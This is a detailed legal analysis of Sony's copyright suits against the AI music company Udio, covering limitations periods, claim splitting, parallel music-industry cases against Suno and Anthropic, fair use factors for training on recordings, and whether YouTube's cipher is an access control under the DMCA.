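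In the Second Circuit, the limitations period for a copyright infringement claim starts when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The court adopted this discovery rule in *Psihoyos v. John Wiley & Sons* (2014). Under the alternative rule, the period starts when the infringement occurs, even if the owner doesn't know about it. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the discovery rule applied, so a cautious plaintiff would not rely on it.

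Sony would say that it couldn't have discovered the copying of a particular recording until it searched Udio's data. On that view, it would have until at least 2028 to sue, three years after Hellerstein issued the inspection protocol. Udio could answer that Sony had reason to suspect copying across its catalogue by April 25, 2024, when the labels demanded that Udio stop. Sony's new complaint quotes several observers who said publicly in April and May 2024 that Udio appeared to have trained on copyrighted music.

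| When the clock starts | Three-year deadline |
|---|---|
| When Udio copied the recording, for example on January 15, 2024 | January 15, 2027 |
| When the labels sent their demand letter, on April 25, 2024 | April 25, 2027 |
| When Sony could first identify the recording in the data, in March 2025 at the earliest | March 2028 at the earliest |

The January date is only an example, since Sony does not say in its complaint when Udio copied each recording. Sony filed on July 20, 2026, so it met the deadline for anything Udio copied on or after July 20, 2023, even if a court rejects the discovery rule.

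The first lawsuit was very unlikely to end before April 2027. Discovery was still under way in December 2026, with summary judgment and perhaps a trial to follow, and an appeal could add another year or more. If Sony had waited for it to end, it could have lost its claims over the original copying, although each new infringement starts its own three-year period. Udio could have agreed in writing to pause the limitations period, but it had little reason to help Sony preserve a claim worth up to $4.52 billion.

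A dismissal "without prejudice" normally allows a plaintiff to file again, but it doesn't extend the deadline. If a court dismissed the second lawsuit this way in the summer of 2027, a third might be too late. A stay would be much safer for Sony because its July 2026 filing date would still count.

Sony's plan to add more recordings later could also undercut its defense of the second lawsuit. An amendment filed after the deadline can count as if Sony had filed it with the original complaint, but only if the new claims arose from the same "conduct, transaction, or occurrence". To use that rule, Sony would have to stress how closely the recordings are connected, while its defense against claim splitting depends on stressing how separate they are. The legal tests are not identical, but Udio's lawyers could quote one argument against the other.

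### Managing two cases

The federal court in Manhattan can assign related cases to one judge. The party filing a case says whether it is related to an earlier one, and the judges consider how much the parties and events overlap, whether separate judges might issue conflicting orders, and how much work they would duplicate. Sony's two lawsuits fit these criteria well.

Press coverage in July did not name the judge for the second lawsuit. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *After Judge Hellerstein denies leave to amend to add 30,000 songs* (2026) predicted that both Sony lawsuits would end up before Hellerstein, because a California judge had kept both of the music publishers' cases against Anthropic. The prediction is more plausible because another case against Udio apparently moved to Hellerstein. Law360's *Justice et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2025) listed Judge Margaret Garnett for a class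 action by an independent country singer, but in May 2026 Hellerstein ruled on independent musicians' claims against Udio in what appears to be the same case.

A judge could consolidate the lawsuits under Rule 42, which allows cases to be combined if they share a question of law or fact. Full consolidation would largely recreate the single large case that Hellerstein had refused to allow, but a judge could limit it to particular issues, such as pretrial disputes about Udio's engineering records. Consolidated cases also remain legally separate. In *Hall v. Hall* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a final decision in one of them can be appealed while the others continue.

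Staying the second lawsuit until the court rules on fair use in the first makes more sense. A stay would protect the schedule for the 333 recordings and spare both companies from examining 30,000 sets of ownership documents that may never matter. Sony proposed a similar pause in ownership discovery in May, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music moves to add more than 30,000 copyrighted recordings*, so it would find it hard to argue that a somewhat longer pause would seriously harm it.

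Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported a recent example from the same court, in which Judge Sidney Stein paused late copyright suits against OpenAI, including one by Encyclopaedia Britannica, until he ruled on summary judgment in the earlier cases. The parties in the Britannica case must propose next steps within 30 days of that ruling, and either side can ask him to lift the stay sooner for good cause.

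Udio has a clear interest in asking for similar terms. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reported that Suno, which uses the same law firm, asked for a stay of the labels' second suit against it on October 30. A stay would also let Udio save its claim-splitting defence for later, provided it had raised the defence properly.

Coordinating two cases can still delay the first. In the publishers' litigation against Anthropic, Judge Eumi Lee paused the first case along with the newer ones for 90 days, partly to coordinate them. The pause moved the summary judgment hearing from July 15 to October 21, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026). A similar pause in New York would cause the kind of delay that Hellerstein tried to avoid by refusing the amendment.

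Sony's new filing had no visible effect on the first lawsuit that summer. Williams noted in *AI Litigation Tracker* in late August that the first case's docket had gained no new entries since late June.

### What a fair use ruling would mean for the second case

A ruling on the 333 recordings could decide much of the second lawsuit through issue preclusion, which stops a party from rearguing an issue it has lost. The doctrine applies if the issue is identical in both cases, the parties actually litigated it, the losing side had a full and fair opportunity to do so, and the decision on it was necessary to the result.

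If Udio lost on fair use, Sony would argue that Udio can't reopen the question for 30,117 recordings that it copied in the same way and for the same purpose. Udio could respond that market harm might differ for the more obscure recordings on the second list. That might justify reconsidering the fourth factor, but Udio would have difficulty arguing that training was a different kind of use for each recording. Sony would still have to prove ownership, copying and damages.

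If Udio won, it would use the same doctrine against Sony, and probably against the seven subsidiaries. Sony might argue that the second case contains new evidence of market harm, such as the licences Udio has signed since 2025. A court would be sceptical if Sony could have presented that evidence in the first case. Sony could also try to pursue its separate objection to Udio's permanent library of copied files, unless the first ruling covered that too.

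The court must rule separately on the circumvention claim, because Sony contends that fair use is no defence to it. Hellerstein has said he needs more facts to decide whether YouTube's encryption controls access in the way the law requires, Music Business Worldwide reported. His decision would affect thousands of downloads in the second case.

A summary judgment ruling is not always final. If Hellerstein rejected fair use, damages would remain undecided, and if he accepted it, the circumvention claim might remain. Courts in the Second Circuit can sometimes give a decision preclusive effect before final judgment if it is firm enough. But if Hellerstein also had the second case, he could simply apply his earlier reasoning. He did this in May when he let the independent musicians' circumvention claim proceed and wrote that he saw "no reason to deviate from my reasoning in Sony", according to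 MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026).

The risk of claim preclusion would grow once the first lawsuit reached a final judgment, even if Sony won. If a court considered all the copying to be one claim, a win on 333 recordings could bar Sony from recovering for the other 30,117. Sony could reduce that risk by asking Hellerstein to state in the judgment that it does not affect the second lawsuit. If he declined and a court later dismissed the second case, Sony could still challenge his June 29 ruling in a timely appeal from the first.

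## How other judges have ruled on adding works to AI copyright cases

Between October 2024 and August 2026, four federal judges, including Hellerstein, each kept a music company from adding works to a pending copyright case. All four companies then filed second lawsuits. A fifth judge let a group of authors update their list of books. Four of the five cases are about AI training, and the labels' case against Suno is the closest to Sony's.

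### The request to add 61,026 recordings against Suno

On May 21, 2026, a day before Sony's motion against Udio, Universal and Sony asked Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV in Massachusetts for permission to add 61,026 recordings to the 560 in their case against Suno (No. 1:24-cv-11611). The labels and Saylor both described 61,026 as the number of additional works, though some reports treat it as the new total. Fact discovery, which covers documents and witnesses but not experts, was due to close five weeks after the request.

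Because the deadline for amendments had passed about a year and a half earlier, UMG Recordings accepted that the labels needed good cause under Rule 16(b), the stricter standard that Sony avoided in New York. The two sides therefore argued at length about who had wasted time.

Their briefs largely agree on the dates. The labels filed their motion 416 days after the court issued the protocol for inspecting Suno's training data:

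| Period | Days | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| March 31 to May 16, 2025 | 46 | The labels plan how to use Audible Magic |
| May 16 to October 22, 2025 | 159 | The two sides negotiate the search |
| October 22, 2025 to January 15, 2026 | 85 | Experts prepare and run the search, then filter the results |
| January 15 to May 21, 2026 | 126 | The labels check their rights and prepare the motion |

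The labels blamed Suno for the long negotiation. On June 27, 2025, Suno agreed to let the labels' experts start fingerprinting its files, but not to let them send the fingerprints to Audible Magic. On July 8, after the labels said their experts were about to travel, Suno withdrew its permission to fingerprint the files. According to the labels, the magistrate judge handling the dispute was sceptical of Suno's security concerns.

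Suno replied that the labels, in their early plans, had asked for live access to its business systems and left important technical details open. It also blamed them for demanding that it concede ownership of unnamed recordings, and for trying to identify their competitors' music in its data. On September 5, Suno proposed a way to exclude the competitors, and the labels took until September 30 to respond. Suno calculated that withdrawing its permission in July had caused a delay of only ten days, because the fingerprinting took about that long and the results were useless until the two sides agreed on the next step.

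Both sides seem to share responsibility for those 159 days. Suno's calculation is fair for the July episode, but it leaves out the rest of the negotiation.

The labels' delay is harder to defend for the last 126 days, when they already had the results. Suno pointed out that the labels had earlier told the court they "systematically ensure" that the recordings they send to Audible Magic match their Copyright Office deposits, and asked why they then needed four months to check. That objection is only partly right, because a label can know that two recordings are identical without knowing whether it still holds the US rights. Universal also consulted artists' representatives about which artists to include.

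The labels told Saylor that some of the new recordings had featured in earlier lawsuits and that the ownership documents for those were already assembled. They could have asked to add that group in February, with more than four months of discovery left, without waiting to finish the whole list.

### Saylor's refusal

On July 2, three days after Hellerstein's ruling, Suno sent a letter urging Saylor to rule the same way. Its lawyers wrote that Hellerstein's considerations were "equally present - or more material" in their case, Complete Music Update reported. The labels wanted to add twice as many works as Sony did. Lawyers in the Suno case had also begun depositions, or pretrial questioning of witnesses under oath, and the court had set a deadline for summary judgment motions.

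On August 18, Judge Saylor refused to let the labels add the works. He wrote that they were entitled to pursue valid claims and that "the magnitude of the alleged infringement is not a defense", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. But he expected a fair use ruling to resolve the main issue in the case, and held that Suno was entitled to a timely one. He wrote that adding so many works would have "obvious consequences of complexity and delay" and would probably prejudice Suno at that late stage, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026).

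His reasons closely resemble Hellerstein's, but none of the passages in these reports mentions the Udio ruling, so they don't establish that he relied on it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works* (2026) compared his decision with the Udio and Anthropic rulings, but the comparison appears to be the website's own. The same law firm had opposed both of the labels' requests with similar arguments, so the two judges could easily have reached the same answer independently.

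The reported passages also don't establish who caused the delay, which is surprising because diligence is the main question under Rule 16(b). Saylor seems to have considered the effect on the case serious enough to refuse the request regardless of who was at fault.

On the same day, he let the labels add their claim that Suno had circumvented YouTube's encryption. Suno had told them in May 2025 that it used downloading tools such as YT-DLP, and they asked to add the claim about four months later, in September. They took about as long to act on the Audible Magic results, so their speed can't explain why one request succeeded and the other failed.

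The circumvention request came eight months earlier in the case. It also raised technical questions common to all the recordings, while the longer list would have required ownership evidence for each of 61,026 works. Saylor was willing to accept a late change, even one that needed more evidence, if it did not require separate evidence for each added recording.

### The second suit against Suno

Saylor told the labels that they could sue separately over the additional recordings and that the new case would probably come to him. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that he found neither option appealing but preferred two parallel lawsuits.

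The labels filed the new case (No. 1:26-cv-14275) on September 18, a month after the refusal. It covers 60,202 recordings, and the plaintiffs are two Universal companies, Sony Music Entertainment and nine Sony affiliates, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The court assigned the case to Saylor. The labels also object to Suno's newer v6 models, saying Suno trained them indirectly on unlicensed music, Campbell reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026).

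Suno answered on October 20 with a long list of defences, including fair use, misuse of copyright and invalid registrations. The list in PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) does not include claim splitting. Suno would have struggled to raise that defence because it had told Saylor in June that "the solution is for them to file a new suit". Reports of Udio's opposition to Sony's motion mention no such invitation, so Sony has less protection against it in New York.

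Suno did plead that the labels sued too late. This defence could hurt the labels more than it would hurt Sony in its case against Udio. Suno launched in July 2023, more than three years before the second suit, so any copying for its first public model falls outside the three-year limit unless that limit runs from when the labels discovered the copying.

Saylor's refusal to allow the amendment may do more than delay the labels. If he had allowed it, they could have argued that the new claims counted as filed in June 2024.

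On October 30, Suno asked Saylor to stay the second case until he rules on summary judgment in the first. It argued that both cases involve the same claims, facts and defences, PayAuthors reported. A ruling in the first could settle whether the training was fair use and whether YouTube's encryption counts as an access control. It could also settle the labels' market dilution theory that a flood of AI-generated music reduces the value of their recordings. Suno also said it was preserving the relevant data. Saylor had said in August that he could stay a parallel case, but no ruling on the request had been reported by early December.

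In June, Suno argued that evidence about 560 recordings would not necessarily establish market harm to 60,000 others. It now argues that the larger case should wait for a decision on the 560. The two positions are compatible, since a ruling can settle most of the legal questions without settling market harm for every work. But if Suno won the first case and then argued that the ruling decided the second, the labels could quote its June brief against it.

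A stay would also come close to the labels' proposal in May to decide fair use before most of the ownership disputes. The main difference is that the 60,202 recordings would be in a separate case while Saylor decided fair use. He has already extended the first case's deadline for motions that could end it, including those for summary judgment, from April 9 to June 22, 2027.

### The music publishers' two cases against Anthropic

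In October 2023, music publishers including Concord and Universal's publishing arm sued Anthropic, alleging that it had copied lyrics to train its AI chatbot Claude and that Claude reproduced them for users. The case covered 499 songs, and the deadline for asking to amend the complaint was December 2, 2024.

On August 11, 2025, the publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee for permission to add a piracy claim, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). They alleged that Anthropic had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download pirated books, including collections of their lyrics and sheet music. BitTorrent users normally upload parts of a file while downloading it, so the publishers also wanted to sue over distribution. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025) reported that they had found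 more than a thousand illegal copies of sheet music in one pirate library.

The publishers also wanted to add more songs, potentially thousands, but had not yet identified them. They asked for another three months to do so, though fact discovery was due to close in ten weeks.

The publishers said they learned about the piracy only in July 2025, from a ruling in *Bartz*, the authors' case against Anthropic. They accused Anthropic of hiding the piracy. During discovery, Anthropic had named three data sources as the most likely to contain lyrics and said that checking every dataset would be an enormous burden.

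Anthropic damaged the publishers' motion by pointing out, in its *Defendant's Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Second Amended Complaint* (2025), that the *Bartz* authors had publicly alleged the same downloading in August 2024. The publishers had cited those allegations that month when they opposed Anthropic's attempt to have one judge hear both cases, arguing that the two cases involved different sources of data. Anthropic also said it had given the publishers dozens of documents that mentioned the pirate libraries, and that they had quoted one in an earlier complaint.

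The publishers knew enough in 2024 to investigate, though they may not have known that the pirated books contained their songs. After the July ruling, it took them less than two weeks to allege that the datasets contained their works.

The stricter good-cause standard applied here too, and Lee refused the request at a hearing on October 8, 2025. "I don't see any diligence in terms of exploring this theory," she said, as Miller reported in *Anthropic won't face US claims over shadow libraries from music publishers* (2025). She gave no further reasons in her written order. She extended discovery by three weeks, but the publishers had wanted two months, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *No Bartz II. Judge Lee rejects Concord Music's request to amend complaint* (2025).

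Suno later cited this decision as an example of a court refusing to let music companies add works. Lee did reject that part of the motion, but her reported remarks are about the publishers' failure to investigate the piracy, so they support Suno's argument about delay better than its argument about the number of recordings.

The ruling also left the publishers in a weaker position than Sony. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Does Concord Music now face claim preclusion on Anthropic's alleged bittorrenting* (2025) noted that reports of the hearing do not suggest that Lee invited a separate lawsuit, and questioned whether the publishers could still bring the piracy claim.

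The publishers sued again anyway on January 28, 2026. The new complaint covered 20,517 works, 41 times as many as the first, and its piracy claim involved 714 of them. It also named two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, as defendants, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026). At the maximum of $150,000 per work, Anthropic's theoretical exposure rose from about $75 million to about $3.1 billion.

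On March 10, Anthropic asked the court to pause the new case until it resolved key issues in the first. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers' Second Lawsuit* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that the publishers were repeating "the same infringement theories already being litigated" and adding the piracy claim. Lee paused both cases for 90 days, and the second had resumed by August.

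On August 3, Anthropic and Amodei each asked the court to dismiss parts of the second suit. According to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026), Anthropic challenged the claims that Claude's output copied lyrics and that the company had removed copyright management information, such as songwriters' names. Amodei argued that the publishers had alleged no facts showing that he had copied anything himself. Anthropic did not ask the court to dismiss the piracy claim against it.

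In November 2026, a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to revise their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. This ruling must have come in the second suit, because that suit involved over 20,000 songs and named Amodei as a defendant. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* also places the August motions in that suit.

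The dismissal was probably partial, and the piracy claim against Anthropic probably survived, because the motions covered only part of the complaint. Law360's headline gives the impression of a complete win for the company. The motions challenged the substance of particular claims. In the accounts of them, neither Anthropic nor Amodei argued that the publishers had wrongly split one claim between two lawsuits.

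### Epidemic Sound's case against Meta

Epidemic Sound, which licenses background music, sued Meta in 2022 over the use of its recordings on Facebook and Instagram. The case raised the same procedural problem, though it is not about AI training.

On October 10, 2024, the federal court in northern California refused to let Epidemic Sound add more works from its catalogue. According to Suno's June brief, the court said that Epidemic Sound would have to produce all its evidence of registration and ownership for the new works, and that the change would "unduly delay" the case and make a complicated lawsuit "even more unmanageable".

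Suno described this as the court rejecting the "possibility" that Epidemic Sound could ask to amend. The judge may have been responding to a suggestion rather than a full motion, which would make the ruling a weaker precedent. The passages Suno quoted concern delay and workload, which a judge can consider under either Rule 15 or Rule 16. They don't mention whether Epidemic Sound had been diligent.

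Epidemic Sound filed a second suit over other works on December 2, 2025, almost fourteen months after the ruling. Because of that delay, the three-year filing limit could bar any claims over older copying.

### The authors' case over Mosaic's models

The one successful request came in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* (2025). Authors had sued the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML, alleging that they used pirated books to train language models. The judge let the authors update their list of works even though they had delayed for more than a year.

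The judge considered whether the delay was undue under Rule 15. With several months of discovery left, the defendants still had time to investigate the changes. The authors were adding their own books, so their list was bound to be far shorter than a record company's. They did not need a second lawsuit to bring those books before the court.

### A standard tactic or a result of secrecy?

Suno told Saylor that the labels' request came from the "standard playbook of aggregate music rightsholders". Suno said music companies sue over a few representative works, spend years in discovery and then try to expand the list enormously just before discovery closes.

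All four refusals came in cases brought by music companies, and three of those cases included plaintiffs owned by Universal or Sony. In 2024, the labels openly said they planned to expand their lists of works in the cases against both Suno and Udio.

But these similarities don't prove that the plaintiffs shared a tactic. The publishers suing Anthropic used different lawyers from the labels, and their late request followed a ruling in someone else's case. The defendants did share a law firm, Latham & Watkins, and one of its lawyers, Brittany Lovejoy, appears on both Anthropic's opposition and Suno's. In both briefs the defence complains about changes at "the eleventh hour", so some of the resemblance between these cases comes from how the defence described them.

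Deliberate delay would also have been a poor strategy. It failed in all four cases and left the plaintiffs paying for two lawsuits. With a complete list a year earlier, the labels would have had a better chance of adding it, and the larger damages claim would have pressured Suno and Udio for longer.

The labels argued that refusing their request would "reward Suno for its obstructionism". They are right that only Suno knew what was in its training data and that it refused to tell them before they sued. Suno had a reasonable explanation, which was that the industry's letter asking for the data did not promise to keep it confidential. But its secrecy still prevented the labels from preparing a full list in 2024.

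The defendants' secrecy explains why the original lists of works were short, but it only partly explains why the plaintiffs asked to expand them so near the end of discovery. The labels had access to Suno's data from April 2025 and a filtered list of matches from January 2026. In the Anthropic case, the publishers had public allegations to investigate a year before they acted.

Judges could reduce the problem by setting a deadline for the final list of works, counted from the day the defendant makes its data available. The plaintiff would then have a fair chance to search the data, and the defendant would know the size of the case well before summary judgment. Judges would have to extend the deadline if the defendant obstructed the search.

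### What separates the grant from the refusals

| Case | Request | Timing | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony v. Udio | From 333 to 30,442 recordings | Five weeks before document production was due to close | Refused: more work and a later fair use ruling | Second suit after three weeks |
| Universal and Sony v. Suno | 61,026 recordings added to 560 | Five weeks before fact discovery was due to close | Refused: complexity and delay | Second suit after one month |
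| Concord v. Anthropic | Potentially thousands of songs added to 499, plus a piracy claim | Ten weeks before fact discovery was due to close | Refused: lack of diligence | Second suit after almost four months |
| Epidemic Sound v. Meta | More works from its catalogue | About two years into the case | Refused: more discovery and delay | Second suit after almost fourteen months |
| Authors v. Databricks and MosaicML | Updated list of the authors' books | Several months of discovery left | Allowed despite criticism of the delay | Case continued with the new list |

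Neither the choice of rule nor the length of the delay explains these results. Sony lost under what was very probably the more generous rule, while the labels in Massachusetts and the publishers in California lost under the stricter one. The authors succeeded after a delay of more than a year.

The rulings make more sense if judges compared the work a change would create with the time left to do it. The authors' update could fit into several months. The publishers needed longer just to identify their songs than the schedule allowed for all remaining discovery, and Universal and Sony had five weeks for tens of thousands of ownership records.

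Only one request succeeded, and the authors who made it had both more time and a shorter list. None of the five judges had to consider a very long list early in discovery. These rulings are therefore too little evidence to separate the effect of time from the effect of the list's length.

The second lawsuits are more encouraging for Sony. No court is known to have dismissed any of them for splitting a claim. Udio could still raise that defence, but Anthropic and Suno, the defendants in the two most similar cases, have concentrated on asking for a stay of the second lawsuit until the first is decided.

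## What the court will decide about the 333 recordings

Hellerstein still has to decide whether training Udio's models on Sony's recordings was fair use, and whether Udio broke a separate law in how it obtained music from YouTube.

Udio admitted many of the basic facts on April 29, 2026, in its *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to First Amended Complaint* (2026). It admits that it took audio from YouTube as training data, used YT-DLP to get some of its data, and built its models by showing a computer program a vast number of recordings. But it does not concede that Sony owns any particular recording.

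### A technical process or a rival product

The first fair use factor is the purpose and character of the use. Courts ask whether the defendant used the work for something new, which lawyers call a transformative use, or for much the same purpose as the original. A commercial motive counts against the defendant.

Udio calls its training "a back-end technological process, invisible to the public" that leads to a new, non-infringing product. On this view, Udio copied the recordings only to analyse them. Udio (2024) also pointed to a user who made a song for his marriage proposal, and to a former musician who had lost the use of his hands and began making music again with the service.

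Courts have accepted similar arguments about copying that the public doesn't see. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court in California allowed Accolade to copy Sega's software so it could work out how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit allowed Google to scan millions of books so that people could search them. The Google decision binds Hellerstein, but Google's tool gave people information about books, while Udio's uses its training on music to make more music.

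Sony builds its argument on that difference. In their October 2025 complaint, UMG Recordings and Sony rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which a photographer objected to the licensing of a Warhol portrait based on her picture of Prince. The Supreme Court held that a use with the same purpose as the original is more likely to replace it, and so less likely to be fair. The labels quote David Ding, Udio's first chief executive, who wanted music that "sounds indistinguishable from music that's created by professional human producers". They also argue that Udio's revenue grows with the number of files its users generate.

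Much of the decision depends on which use the court examines. Udio's purpose is quite different from a record company's if the court looks only at the training process, but similar if it looks at what the training is for, because both companies supply music to listeners.

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train its chatbot Claude on books by three authors. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against thirteen authors who had sued over Meta's Llama models. Both judges considered the training highly transformative. But chatbots can translate, write code and answer questions, and only a small part of what they do competes with novelists. Udio's models make music, so Sony can argue more convincingly than the authors could that the new works serve the same purpose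 as the old ones.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025) helps Sony more. A Delaware judge rejected Ross's fair use defense for using material from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a competing research tool. The comparison is imperfect because Ross's tool found existing cases and did not generate new text. Law360's *6 Copyright Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026* (2026) includes the appeal.

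How Udio obtained its files may also matter. Alsup's ruling for Anthropic did not cover the company's library of pirated books, whereas Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from pirate sites as a step towards training. Sony can use Alsup's reasoning against the library of recordings it says Udio has kept. However, YouTube is not a pirate site, and the labels upload music there themselves, so Sony would have to persuade Hellerstein that copying a free stream is comparable to downloading a pirated book.

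### Creative works, copied in full

The second factor, the nature of the work, favours Sony. Copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones, and commercial music is creative. But this factor rarely decides a case, and the authors in California lost even though it favoured them.

The third factor is the amount copied. The labels argue that Udio copied all of each recording, which normally weighs against fair use. But in the Google case, the Second Circuit accepted the copying of whole books because the search tool needed them. The court was more concerned with how much of each book the tool let the public read.

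That reasoning helps Udio much less if users can get recognisable parts of the original recordings out of its models. The labels say their tests produced close imitations of famous songs, but they did not claim that the output contained the original sound. Hellerstein may therefore give the third factor little weight unless discovery produces stronger evidence.

### Harm to the market for Sony's music

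The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the original. Sony can point to licence fees that Udio did not pay, to customers who choose an imitation over a Sony record, and to a large volume of AI music that leaves less attention and money for everyone else.

Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for AI training licences. They were concerned that counting them would be circular, because a copyright owner can always say that the defendant should have paid for the disputed use.

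Sony has better precedents in New York. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about a company that photocopied journal articles for its researchers, the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees because publishers already had a workable way to sell such licences. In 2014 Hellerstein held that TVEyes, a service that recorded television and radio, was making fair use of Fox News broadcasts when it let subscribers search them and watch clips. The Second Circuit reversed him on the clips in 2018, largely because TVEyes had deprived Fox of licensing revenue.

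Udio's own licences are therefore useful evidence for Sony because they help show that the market exists, but they are not conclusive. Udio signed them after it had trained its first models, and the Universal and Warner deals settled lawsuits, so the price may partly reflect the cost of litigation. The licences can also cover more than training. Music Business Worldwide reported that David Israelite of the music publishers' association described Udio as a platform for reworking music in the distinct styles of songwriters and artists. The Merlin and Kobalt deals are probably better evidence, since neither company was a plaintiff in the labels' case.

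The first factor also affects the fourth. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a case about concert posters in a book on the Grateful Dead, the Second Circuit held that copyright owners can't claim lost fees from a transformative market just because they are willing to sell licences there. If Hellerstein finds the training transformative, Udio's licences will be weaker evidence of market harm.

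The labels cite "Reveries of the Boss", a Udio track with vocals that resemble Bruce Springsteen's, as an example of direct substitution. They said it was available on Spotify and Amazon, where it competed with his own recordings. They also argue that someone who would have licensed a Springsteen recording could instead generate a soundalike at almost no cost.

Udio has a good reply to that example, because the law lets anyone imitate the sound of a record. Udio can argue that competition from a lawful imitation isn't a harm that the recording copyright protects against. Novelists don't have this problem, because a book that imitates another too closely can infringe even if the writer retyped every word. This is the main reason the market argument could be harder to make for recordings than for books.

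Chhabria's theory of market dilution might help Sony overcome this problem. He reasoned that AI can produce so many competing works, including songs, that it harms the market for human ones even when no output infringes. He thought copyright owners would often win on this ground, but the thirteen authors lost because they presented no meaningful evidence of such harm. Alsup rejected the idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books.

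Music is a promising test of Chhabria's theory because streaming services usually divide a pool of revenue by number of plays. A play of an AI track can therefore reduce Sony's share even if the listener never meant to replace a Sony recording.

A Udio track that nobody plays does Sony little harm, so Sony needs evidence of how many Udio tracks reach streaming services, how often people listen to them, and what those people would otherwise have played. It is looking for similar evidence against Suno. In October, *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) reported that Universal and Sony had filed a motion to make DistroKid, a music distributor, disclose how much AI music reaches streaming services.

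Udio's service has also changed. The labels quoted terms that let users exploit their tracks commercially, but Udio denies that its current terms contain that language. A new restriction might reduce future harm, but it would not undo any harm from tracks users had already released.

Sony may need less proof than the authors did. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit required the defendant to show that its free lending of scanned books did not harm the market. It ruled for the publishers even though they had offered little data of their own. Udio therefore can't rely only on gaps in Sony's figures.

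No US court appears to have decided whether training a music generator is fair use. The closest pending decision is in the music publishers' first case against Anthropic, which concerns lyrics. At a hearing in late October 2026, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She also complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of AI output at issue, but neither remark shows how she will rule. A win for the publishers would only partly guide Hellerstein, because they say Claude reproduces their lyrics, whereas Sony isn't suing over Udio's output.

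The second of the four fair-use factors favours Sony, and the third could be close to neutral. Sony's prospects on the first and fourth look better than the authors' did in the California cases, because Udio sells music and New York courts give more weight to lost licence fees. Udio's best chance is to persuade Hellerstein that training is transformative and that copyright law allows the resulting competition.

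### Getting past YouTube's encryption

Stream ripping means saving a permanent copy of audio or video that a service offers only for streaming. According to the labels, every YouTube video has two web addresses, one for the page and one for the media file. Users see the page's address, but YouTube hides the file's address with what the labels call a rolling cipher, an encryption method that YouTube changes from time to time. Programs such as YT-DLP find the hidden address and download the file.

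The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 distinguishes between access controls and copy controls. An access control stops people from reaching a work without an authorised step, such as entering a password. A copy control lets them see or hear the work but stops them from copying it. The law forbids bypassing an access control, but for copy controls it forbids only supplying the tools to bypass them. If the rolling cipher is purely a copy control, Udio did not break this law by getting around it.

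In its motion to dismiss the claim, Udio (2025) argued that the labels' own description made the cipher a copy control. Udio reasoned that the encryption prevents only downloading, because anyone can play the music on YouTube for free. The labels replied that one measure can control both access and copying. They compared YouTube to a DVD, whose owner may watch the film on a licensed player but may not break the encryption to access it another way.

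Hellerstein (2026) let the claim proceed on April 15 in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. He found it plausible that YouTube regulates access and that Udio got around its measures, but the complaint did not explain how those measures work in enough detail for him to classify them. He left that question to be decided on the evidence and allowed Udio to raise its arguments again later.

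His May ruling for the independent musicians covered Spotify as well as YouTube, MLex reported. A New York federal judge has also refused to dismiss a proposed class action over YouTube videos that Runway AI allegedly scraped for training, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. These rulings show that such claims can get past the first stage, but they don't settle what the cipher is.

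The parallel order in the Suno case gives a clearer idea of what the evidence will have to show. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, compared the cipher with technologies that other courts had already considered:

| Protection | Easy way around it? | Did it control access? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs (2017) | No, viewers needed a licensed player | Yes |
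| Check between a Lexmark printer and its toner cartridge (2004) | Yes, the printer's owner could read the software from its memory | No |
| Server check in the game *World of Warcraft* (2010) | Yes, buyers could open the game's code, graphics and sounds offline | No, for those elements |
| USB key for a database of drilling records (2020) | Yes, other software could open the database | No |

Saylor concluded from these cases that free access doesn't decide the issue. A film studio could give away a licensed player with every disc, and the encryption would still control access. The question is whether an ordinary viewer's request has to pass through the cipher. He inferred from the complaint that YouTube's video player must decrypt the file's address before it can play anything, and nobody had suggested another easy way to reach the recordings.

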